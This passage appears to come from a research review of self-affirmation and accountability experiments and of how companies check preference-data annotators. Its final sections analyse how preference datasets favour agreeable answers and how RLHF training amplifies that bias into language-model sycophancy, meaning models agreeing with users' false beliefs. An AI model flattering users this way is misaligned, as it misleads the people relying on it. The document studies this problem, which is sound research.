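One explanation is that a political fact threatens a person's group more than the person. Writing about her sense of humour may remind a Republican of her own good qualities, but it does not improve her party's reputation. This is plausible, but self-affirmation theory counts group membership as one source of a person's self-worth, so the exercise should also help with threats to the group. The explanation also does not easily explain why affirmation worked in Cohen and colleagues' experiments on capital punishment and abortion. Affirmation has also failed on subjects other than politics. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* cites a 2017 experiment by Reavis and colleagues on parents with negative views of vaccines. Affirmation did not make them more willing to vaccinate their children, and may have made them less willing.

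People may also do the self-affirmation exercise carelessly online. Nyhan and Reifler's first experiment asked for only "a few sentences", less than laboratory participants usually write. Researchers seldom check whether the exercise made people feel more secure, because asking might itself affirm them. This makes it hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or the exercise was done badly. But carelessness does not fit all the evidence. Nyhan and Reifler's later experiments kept people on the writing page for a minimum time, and the experiment on temperatures excluded anyone who failed an attention check, yet the results were still inconsistent. People who pass an attention check may still write carelessly, however.

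A simpler possibility is that the early effects were inflated. The capital punishment experiments were small, and one of their main results was only just significant. Lyons and his colleagues mention evidence that unsuccessful studies are missing from other areas of self-affirmation research too. They also doubt that the right conditions would restore the effect. Replication projects in psychology have found that when an effect averages zero, it usually does not vary much from place to place, so there is little variation for a hidden condition to explain.

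Nyhan and Reifler also suggest that people may not resist corrections as much as the theory assumes. If a clear graph persuades most people, affirmation has little defensiveness left to remove.

Inflation seems the best supported of these explanations, since even on health the average effect is far below the early ones. But it may not explain the whole gap between health and politics. If political answers had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, an effect as large as the one on accepting health messages, occurring only among threatened people, would be about 0.04. That is well outside the interval from the 11 experiments. However, the health figures come from a search of the literature and the political ones from a request for unpublished work, and that difference alone could produce a good part of the gap.

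### Accountability and accuracy

Aleksovska et al. (2019) give the most favourable overall assessment of accountability. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, they review 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, with participants including auditors, negotiators, shoppers and young footballers. They conclude that accountability has many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, but warn that laboratory results do not always carry over to public administration.

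The review sorts findings by theme, so it is more useful for showing what accountability can affect than how large the effects are. It draws on published articles and books, which probably include few failed experiments, and its coverage ends just before several of the less favourable results appeared.

One of these came from Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Participants learned to estimate, from 0 to 50, how poisonous imaginary bugs were based on their legs, antennae, wings and spots. They made 250 practice judgments and learned the right answer after each one. On 20 of these, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. They knew this in advance, but not which judgments they would have to explain. The better the other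 person did using a participant's explanations, the better that participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

In the first experiment, with 144 participants, a complicated formula determined the poison level, and people did best by remembering similar bugs. The researchers expected accountability to make people look for simple rules and therefore do worse. In the second, with 110 participants, each feature added a fixed amount of poison per step, so looking for rules should have helped. Neither prediction came true. In the final test, the average error in the first experiment was 6.2 points for accountable people and 5.5 for people who did not have to explain anything. In the second experiment, it was 6.2 and 5.8, respectively. The data from the second experiment were about 11 times more likely if accountability made no difference than if it improved accuracy.

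Accountability did not change people's strategies either. It made participants slightly less confident, but only in the judgments they had just explained. Most explanations were fairly superficial, and participants who gave better ones were no more accurate than the rest.

These results contrast with Tetlock and Kim's experiment, in which accountable people made more accurate personality predictions. They also contrast with *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), which found in three studies that people made better judgments on simple tasks when they had to answer for their method instead of their results. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that answering for results may have worsened those judgments, and that answering for the method may not have improved them. De Langhe and colleagues' comparison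 cannot show whether the first hurt or the second helped, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included a group that did not have to explain its judgments.

Their own test was mild, however, because participants had to explain fewer than a tenth of their judgments and nobody questioned them in person. Everyone also earned money for accuracy, so accountability may have added little motivation. Participants judged whether imaginary bugs were poisonous, which people have no reason to be defensive about, so the experiment provides little evidence about defensive judgment. It does provide evidence against the broader idea that having to give reasons makes people think better.

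Lerner and Tetlock's advice that an audience should care more about how people judge than about the result also has weaker support than it once seemed to. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combines nine experiments and finds no significant difference between the two kinds of accountability (−0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.03). Process accountability did better on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones, but it would be unwise to design anything around this pattern, because results varied enormously even within each type of task and only three experiments used simple tasks. The paper also lists the same two group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated studies, which is probably an error.

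### Accountability and bias

Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, reported that accountability makes people less loss averse, meaning less inclined to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Vieider attributed this to greater mental effort. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible, but neither had any effect in two experiments. Their third experiment closely followed Vieider's materials and procedure, with almost twice as many participants. It also found no effect, and the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that accountability had none.

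In 2021, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw, which tested ways of getting people to stop investing in failing projects. Their first experiment followed the original as closely as possible but did not reproduce its effects, so they ran another with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Another entry, *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, lists a 2020 replication as mixed. The decoy effect is the tendency to find an option more attractive when a clearly worse version of it is also available. Since the original study examined regret as well as accountability, a mixed result may not count against accountability.

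Experiments on moral judgment come closer to defensive judgment than those on loss aversion and the decoy effect, which do not depend on wanting a particular conclusion to be true. Bocian et al. found that people judge the moral character of those they like too favourably, and that accountability removed this bias in a study with 376 participants. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) examines a related bias, in which people judge a wrongdoer more kindly if they themselves profit from the wrongdoing.

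The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. In the first, with 668 participants, telling some people about the bias eliminated it. The researchers then tested accountability in three studies with a total of 2,239 participants, and it did not reduce the bias. In a fifth study, with 641 participants, they found no evidence that combining education with accountability reduced it. This result is puzzling if education works as well as the first study suggests, so education needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

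Lu and colleagues think accountability may fail when nobody really examines people's judgments and the judgments have no consequences. The essay-grading experiments support this, since students lowered their grades for a harsh reader but not for a relaxed one. But researchers could use the same explanation to excuse almost any failure. To test it, they would need to compare weak and strong accountability in the same large experiment, and predict beforehand how strong accountability must be to work.

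### The original experiments on unknown audiences

Tetlock's 1983 experiments and the 1989 experiment on four policy issues remain the main evidence that an unknown audience makes people more self-critical. None of them appears to have a published direct replication, which is surprising for such influential work, though other researchers may have tried and not published. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated*, the atlas's search page, covers more than 4,400 findings with a recorded replication.

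Ploger's study, which found no increase in complexity, is a closer test than the recent experiments on bugs, losses and wrongdoers, but it is only one study. The original 1989 result could easily be too large, because the experiment had only about 41 people in each group. Two groups of that size must differ by about 0.43 standard deviations to reach significance, so a real but modest effect would usually have been either missed or overestimated.

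The table lists the early results beside the later ones. In several rows, the later researchers used a different task or measured a somewhat different outcome.

| Intervention | Outcome | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | Accepting a health warning | 7.23 against 4.15 on a nine-point scale among coffee drinkers | 0.17 standard deviations on average in 34 tests |
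| Self-affirmation | Healthier behavior | 50% bought condoms, against 25% | 0.32 standard deviations on average in 46 tests |
| Self-affirmation | Political attitudes and beliefs | About 0.67 standard deviations in response to evidence on capital punishment | Close to zero in 11 experiments, many without new evidence |
| Accountability to an unknown audience | Complexity of thought | Rose from 1.56 to 2.05 on a seven-point scale | No direct replication found; no increase in Ploger's study |
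| Accountability | Accuracy | Better personality predictions | No improvement in two experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Accountability | Loss aversion | Reduced, according to Vieider | No effect in three experiments by Rollwage and colleagues |
| Accountability | Bias in moral judgment | Favouritism towards liked people disappeared in one study | No reduction in self-interested bias in three studies by Lu and colleagues |

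## Studies of professional raters and paid annotators

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), citing the review by Aleksovska et al., reports that 73% of the samples in accountability experiments were made up of students, and that accountability has consistently had larger effects on students than on professionals. Professionals have training and habits that students lack, and they usually know something about what their employers want.

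Research on working raters mostly concerns accountability and, for people who label data for AI, bonuses for good work. Self-affirmation appears to be untested on working raters.

### Performance ratings

Performance appraisal is convenient for testing accountability because researchers can script an employee's behavior and so know what a fair rating would be. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, had 247 undergraduates play managers in two sessions over two weeks. They worked through a simulated in-tray and watched videotaped scenes of four subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true score by varying the proportion of scenes showing good and bad work. Participants who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the subordinates more accurately.

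In another condition, the researchers told participants that the subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Accountable participants then gave more favourable ratings than unaccountable participants who had been told the same thing. Accountability evidently made people more responsive to the researchers' remark as well as to the evidence on the tape, though raising a rating after such a remark may be sensible if the remark is true.

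Knowing a supervisor's opinion can also make accountable raters less accurate. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for ratings close to the true scores. Half the participants also learned that the supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable participants who knew about the negative rating gave harsher ratings than the others and were less accurate about the overall level of the interviewer's performance.

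The same experiment also tested raters who didn't know the supervisor's view. Tetlock's social contingency model predicts that accountability will make such raters think in more complex ways, but it did not. Nor did it help them distinguish between different aspects of the interviewer's performance. The results therefore support the model's prediction about known audiences but not its prediction about unknown ones. A similar study, *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings*, made the audience more real by having undergraduates expect to justify their ratings to one of their own professors. Results from its control group raised doubts about Tetlock's conclusions on how accountability changes people's decisions.

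All these raters were role-playing, so the experiments show how accountability affects a realistic rating task, but not how it affects someone who has rated employees for ten years.

### Regulators and judges

The 2022 study on regulatory judgment recruited professionals and adapted the murder case from Tetlock's 1983 experiment into a case about a bankrupt semipublic organisation. Participants read 18 pieces of information, nine suggesting that the chief executive had mismanaged the organisation and nine suggesting that he had not. They had limited time and could not take notes or look back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their rating from memory.

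The researcher ran the experiment with 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. For the first two groups, the written material included a notice that someone would assess their judgments. Some participants missed or disregarded the notice, and it had no effect. The researcher therefore made accountability more vivid for the third group, who expected to explain themselves in person to peers and professors in a workshop.

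In this third group, accountable participants recalled more facts correctly and made fewer errors. The differences were about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, judging by the reported statistics. Accountability did not affect whether participants weighed the arguments against each other or just listed them.

The study also looked for recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one read last. Both students and regulators showed it, regulators slightly more. Tetlock had found the opposite, a primacy effect, but his participants thought about the evidence for two minutes before recalling it. According to the abstract of *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, accountability removed the recency bias. But the results section gives statistics comparing accountable and unaccountable judges only for recall and errors, so the claim about recency bias is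 less secure.

The third group differed from the second in profession as well as in how they learned about accountability. Judges may respond more strongly than regulators to any kind of accountability, and the study's strongest evidence about "regulators" comes from judges and lawyers. Still, the failure with the first two groups matters in practice, because most employers would probably use a sentence in the instructions to tell raters that someone may review their work.

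Professional experience helped with accuracy. Nearly half the regulators recalled the case without a mistake, compared with 8% of students. But experience may also bias judgment. In the third group, people who worked in criminal law judged the executive more harshly than the others did, and people in commercial law judged him more leniently. The groups were small, so this could be chance. If the bias is real, better recall would not necessarily remove it, since a judge can remember all 18 facts and still favour one side.

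Outside experiments, accountability often means answering to politicians. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. Authorities with more formal independence did better work, but those with more formal political accountability did not. These measures describe rules for whole organisations, which an official may hardly think about when deciding a case. Officials also tend to know politicians' views, so answering to politicians would not be expected to encourage self-criticism.

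### Advertising staff and their superiors

Raters who don't know which conclusion an audience prefers may still know which way of reasoning it respects. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment with account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies. The staff first judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The researchers varied how informative the data were and whether participants expected to justify their predictions.

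Accountability made account and research staff give the data more weight and creative staff give it less. The researchers suggest that each group used the style of judgment its own superiors favour. Supervisors of account and research staff like numbers, while those in creative departments value empathy and personal judgment. The researchers call this policy bolstering. Unlike ordinary conformity, it did not require anyone to know what a superior thought of a particular advertisement, so hiding the audience's opinion would not have prevented it.

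Accountable staff paid close attention to the data and, sensibly, relied more on their own judgment when the data were uninformative. They did better than the accountable students in laboratory experiments on the dilution effect, who took useless facts more seriously.

Accountability also made the advertising staff more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment on imaginary bugs, by contrast, people became less confident in the judgments they had to explain. Professionals may feel surer once they have prepared a case that their colleagues will accept, which would make them harder to correct later.

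### Answering for the method or the result

The largest long-term experiment supports holding people accountable for results rather than for their method, contrary to what Lerner and Tetlock favoured. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people for ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts at any time.

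All 1,850 received the same 90-minute training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three arrangements:

- Under outcome accountability, only the accuracy of their forecasts counted.
- Under process accountability, only the quality of their method counted. Half the score depended on activities that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and following links to news stories. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful their written reasons were and how well they applied the training.
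- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and method counted equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a question with two possible answers, these scores correspond to assigning the correct answer a probability of about 63%, 61% and 59%.

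The advantage of outcome accountability was smaller for individuals than for group averages, and on one of two measures it was not significant. It came from the later questions, since the process and outcome groups did about equally well on the early ones. Outcome accountability may have left people freer to learn from their mistakes. Forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate in every group. But the process group, which had the most reason to use them, still did worst, so rewarding practices associated with good judgment does not necessarily improve judgment.

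A comparison with unaccountable forecasters, who scored 0.41, suggests that accountability itself helped considerably. This evidence is weaker because the groups were not well matched, as Chang and colleagues concede, and because the unaccountable group received no training or feedback. The lack of feedback might explain the difference, but the lack of training does not seem to, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones.

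Process accountability, in which forecasters expected others to grade their reasoning, made their written reasons more persuasive, although their forecasts were less accurate. Other forecasters changed their predictions after reading 10.6% of the reasons from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group the reasons came from, and the average improvement was also similar.

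de Langhe and colleagues had found an advantage for process accountability on simple tasks, and Chang and colleagues think it may work best where following standard practice reliably leads to good results. Their forecasters had unusually good conditions for learning from outcomes, because every question eventually had a definite answer. Most comparisons between two chatbot answers never get one. A company that wants to hold preference raters accountable for outcomes first has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

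### Two ways to check annotators

Companies that buy preference data worry mainly about annotators who don't try. Researchers have estimated that more than 20% of the choices in many preference datasets are noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company can detect careless annotators when people may legitimately disagree about which answer is better.

In their model, an annotator considers each comparison carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise picks an answer at random. When careful, the annotator chooses each answer with a probability equal to the share of the population that prefers it, such as 0.7 if 70% of people prefer answer A. The company cannot observe η and has to estimate it.

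A company usually checks an annotator's work by having an expert judge a random sample of the same comparisons and counting how often the two agree. Suppose the expert and a careful annotator each have a 70% chance of choosing the more popular answer on every comparison. They will agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An annotator who guesses on one comparison in five will agree with the expert 56.4% of the time. The company would have to check about 10,000 comparisons to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

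Self-consistency checks don't require an expert. The company shows some comparisons to the same annotator twice and counts how often the two choices match. A careful annotator should usually make the same choice again, while someone who guesses will match only half the time. Liu and colleagues assume in their simulations that a careful annotator contradicts themselves 1% of the time. The table shows the resulting agreement rates.

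| Annotator | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 58% | 99% |
| Careful four times in five | 56.4% | 89.2% |

About 60 repeated comparisons would now be enough. The 1% figure is optimistic for close calls, but even if careful annotators contradicted themselves 15% of the time, about 330 repeats would be enough.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well expert checks could work at best on real data, even if the expert knew what share of people preferred each answer. On three of four datasets, reliable checking took between 100 and 500 comparisons per annotator. An annotator might label 1,000 a week, so the experts would have to redo a large part of the work. The company could hire experts to do all the labeling instead, but their work would also need checking. On the fourth dataset, where most comparisons had a clear winner, far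 fewer checks were necessary.

Self-consistency is a sensible test of carelessness, but it cannot detect bias. Suppose annotators see the same pairs twice, and each pair contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. An annotator who always chooses the agreeing answer will repeat their earlier choice every time. Someone who picks the correction nine times in ten, independently on each occasion, will do so only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so the biased annotator would score higher than the fairer one.

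Annotators seem to have steady leanings. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators scored only 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another was the most inclined to see contradictions. These are differences in how people apply a label and need not involve a wish for a particular answer, but they show that an annotator can differ systematically from colleagues and still pass a self-consistency check.

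Expert checks compare an annotator's judgments with an expert's, so they can detect a bias that annotators share, but only if the expert does not share it too. For example, an expert who reliably prefers the correction would disagree with an annotator who reliably prefers flattery. Self-consistency checks cost little because they leave out this second opinion.

### Why a bonus might help

Liu and colleagues use the same model to explain why companies might pay bonuses. In the model, annotators like money and dislike effort, and each further increase in care takes at least as much effort as the last. The company wants careful work but sees only the results of its checks. If it pays a fixed wage, a purely self-interested annotator will take as little care as possible.

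A bonus for passing a check can give annotators a reason to be careful. Suppose a careful annotator passes 90% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. With a $10 bonus, being careful earns an extra $7 on average, so it is worthwhile for an annotator who would make the extra effort for less than $7. But a careful annotator will still lose the bonus one time in ten through bad luck. People who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept this, and the company has to pay it because it can't observe care directly.

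Checking more of an annotator's work reduces the role of luck. Liu and colleagues calculated how fast this shrinks the company's loss, measured against an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each annotator is. If the company checks n comparisons, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus and to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. No other contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its previous size with the bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

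The all-or-nothing bonus does worse because extra care earns annotators almost nothing once they are fairly sure of passing, so they aim only a little above the threshold. More precise checking lets them safely aim closer to it, though they still run some risk of failing by bad luck.

The case for bonuses rests on the model's assumptions, not on evidence that bonuses improved anyone's work. A bonus can only reward what the company checks. Annotators in the model differ in how often they pay attention, but not in what they want to be true. If pay depends on self-consistency, a defensive annotator has no reason to change. On mixed pairs, the contract might even give a fairer annotator a reason to adopt a simple rule, such as always choosing the friendlier answer, because a rule is easy to repeat.

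### Gold questions

Gold questions give annotators a more direct incentive to be right. They are rating tasks with known answers, which a company mixes in with ordinary tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose paying annotators a base wage plus a bonus if their answers to the gold questions show enough care.

The researchers argue that a gold question should have a nearly certain answer, since otherwise a thoughtful annotator may fail it. It should also look like an ordinary task, or annotators will take care only when they recognise a gold question. To find such questions cheaply, they use a reward model and select the comparisons on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

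They then recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and any annotator who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The gold questions looked like the others for half the annotators, while for the other half they included an instruction to choose a particular response to receive the bonus.

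| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven if the annotator passed | Accuracy if the annotator failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden gold questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11.1 percentage points, and questions with instructions by 7.0. The direction makes sense because following an instruction takes less judgment than choosing the safer answer. But the four-point difference could easily be chance, since each group had only 45 annotators, with seven ordinary questions each. The experiment also cannot show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because it had no group without a bonus.

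Two gold questions are far fewer than a company would need. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to about a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognize a small set and answer only those questions well.

Gold questions can in principle expose bias as well as carelessness, because someone other than the annotator decides the right answer. Whether they expose bias depends on which questions the company picks. The Prolific annotators judged whether answers were safe, which probably did not require many of them to give up a cherished belief. A person could pass every gold question about safety and still mark down any answer that contradicted their own views on nutrition or politics.

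Choosing gold questions with a reward model carries another risk. If the raters whose choices trained the model tended to prefer agreement, it may rate agreeable answers as better with high confidence, and the company would then pay annotators for repeating that bias. The researchers suggest that experts could screen the model's selections, which would help if the experts judge the content and don't simply approve whatever the model chose.

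### Asking annotators for reasons

Requiring a written reason is the simplest way to bring accountability into online annotation. The best-known tests come from search engines, where workers rate how relevant a web page is to a topic. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to support each rating with a specific kind of reason. They concluded from 10,000 judgments that reasons made the judgments more reliable and easier to understand.

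In an earlier report on this work, workers who gave reasons were right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 80% to 82% in similar studies that did not ask for reasons. One judgment with a reason was almost as accurate as five judgments without reasons combined. Giving reasons took longer at first, but the difference became negligible as workers got used to the task. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the studies, such as the pay or the web pages used.

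These results are much better than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Having to point to evidence on a web page may force workers to read the page, whereas people judging the bugs already had all the relevant features in front of them. If so, asking for reasons helps mainly by making it harder for workers to skip the work.

Giving reasons can also protect a worker who is right when the answer key is wrong. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* points out that a worker who disagrees with a gold answer can use the reason to show that their own answer is valid. Under a simple bonus scheme, that worker would lose the bonus.

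Evidence from fact-checking is more modest. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had online workers judge the truth of statements, choose a web page as a source and write a justification. Workers whose justifications included text copied from the page tended to give judgments closer to the experts' verdicts. The differences were small, and the study did not randomly assign workers to copy text, so those who did may simply have been the ones who read the page.

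Researchers increasingly ask for written reasons to catch people who choose at random. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), participants compared prose passages and explained each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers flagged people whose explanations were generic, off-topic or inconsistent with their choice. They also ran the explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them, since people who have a chatbot write their reasons skip the thinking that the task was supposed to prompt. But detectors make mistakes, so this screening may also exclude some honest participants.

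None of this shows that giving reasons makes annotators less defensive. An annotator who dislikes a correction can nearly always find a true objection to it, perhaps that it was too long or sounded condescending. Annotators who choose an answer before explaining it may engage in defensive bolstering. In the forecasting tournament, moreover, the people who wrote the most persuasive reasons were not the most accurate.

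There is little evidence on reducing bias directly. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites a 2019 finding that online workers gave less biased subjective judgments when they thought about how other workers might answer, or when someone made them aware of their possible biases. Imagining other people's answers may prompt some of the self-criticism that an unknown audience is supposed to produce. But the effect probably depends on whom they imagine, since thinking about what their own party would like did not help people in the headline experiments.

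The most useful experiment would tell a random half of annotators that a reviewer with unknown views may question them about their choices, and then compare how the two groups judge welcome and unwelcome answers of the same quality. No published experiment appears to have done this.

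## What preference data and training records show about raters' bias

Accountability, payment or self-affirmation could improve preference ratings, but how much depends on how biased the ratings are now and whether defensiveness causes the bias. Published collections of ratings show how often raters choose answers that agree with the user. Some developers also release copies of a model from each stage of training, which show when it became sycophantic.

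In the best-known early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset in terms of 23 features, such as being more truthful or less empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. No feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most important features, but raters also favoured truthful answers. The researchers estimated one effect for matching the user's beliefs, without separating correct beliefs from mistaken ones.

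### How often raters choose agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to classify users' claims as valid or invalid in about 41,800 conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The model also rated each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, how often they preferred the less agreeable one, and the gap between the two.

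| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

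Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Comparisons are more telling when only one of the two answers was wrong, either agreeing when it should have corrected the user or disputing a valid claim. The following percentages are calculated from the published figures.

| Collection | Raters chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Raters chose the answer that wrongly disputed a valid claim |
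|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters marked answers down for disputing a valid claim, but not for agreeing with a bad one. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they chose the wrongly agreeing answer slightly more than half the time. Agreement may not fully explain this, since the answers could also differ in length, detail or style.

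The largest gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues highlight was +23.4 points, for invalid claims about morals and relationships in Chatbot Arena. The corresponding gaps were +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. In a similar conversation from the material used to test the grader, a tenant whose landlord had ignored black mould planned to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. A sycophantic answer said that other tenants ought to know, while a better one sympathised but explained that fake reviews are different from an honest one. Each of the three figures comes from more than 100 comparisons, but a figure based on only slightly more than 100 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

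The direction of the overall gaps is more certain than their size. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges in about 92% of test cases. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, any two graders' verdicts on which answer, if either, was more agreeable matched only 54% to 61% of the time. The gap was positive in every collection with all three graders. In HH-RLHF, it ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points depending on the grader.

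### Why the collections may differ

People rated answers under very different conditions in the three collections. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, can vote for a tie or for neither answer, and learn which models they compared only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these votes agree well with experts' ratings. However, because mixed pairs are a minority of comparisons, visitors and experts could agree well overall and still disagree about those pairs.

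Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF also wrote their own messages. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both honest and helpful.

Community Alignment was a more closely supervised project. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report paying annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Annotators completed training and attention tests, and explained their choice in writing in 44% of comparisons. Staff then audited the explanations. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the rest, along with all the later messages in each conversation.

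The explanations and audits in Community Alignment resemble accountability and may help explain its small gap, but its annotators also saw different answers. For the opening prompts, the researchers asked a single model for several answers that represented diverse values, then added one ordinary answer. Answers can express different values and still agree with the user equally, which may be why 70% of comparisons were ties. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer may sometimes have won because a better model wrote it.

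Moral or interpersonal claims were also more common in Community Alignment, appearing in about 30% of conversations, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF. Language does not seem to explain the small gap, since it was only 0.7 points among the English conversations. The annotators' resistance to flattery also varied by type of claim. Among those in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves. These figures come from small groups, but they suggest that an average close to zero can result from opposite preferences offsetting each other.

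As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The collections differ in so many ways that we can't tell which differences made raters more or less inclined to choose agreement. Finding out would require an experiment in which similar people rate the same answers under different rules.

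### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues define a measure of the bias that matters for training. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they take every mixed pair and find the probability p that raters prefer the agreeing answer. They convert each probability to log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and then average them:

B = average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over all mixed pairs.

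This is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If it is positive, a Bradley-Terry reward model that can reproduce the raters' preferences will on average score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones. Pairs in which both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, cannot create this difference.

The statistic gives extra weight to strong preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because its correction is unusually clear. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the time overall, but the statistic is −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction.

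In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers to a prompt have one score and all correcting answers have another, each unit of optimisation strength multiplies the odds of agreement by p / (1 − p). Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, so the odds are 0.43, and raters choose agreement in 55% of mixed pairs. With an optimisation strength of 5, the odds become

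0.43 × (0.55 / 0.45)⁵ ≈ 1.17,

and the model agrees about 54% of the time. The table gives the results for other preferences, and for a model that begins by agreeing only 2% of the time.

| Raters choose agreement in | Model that agreed 30% of the time | Model that agreed 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 48% of mixed pairs | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% |
| 52% | 39% | 3% |
| 55% | 54% | 5% |
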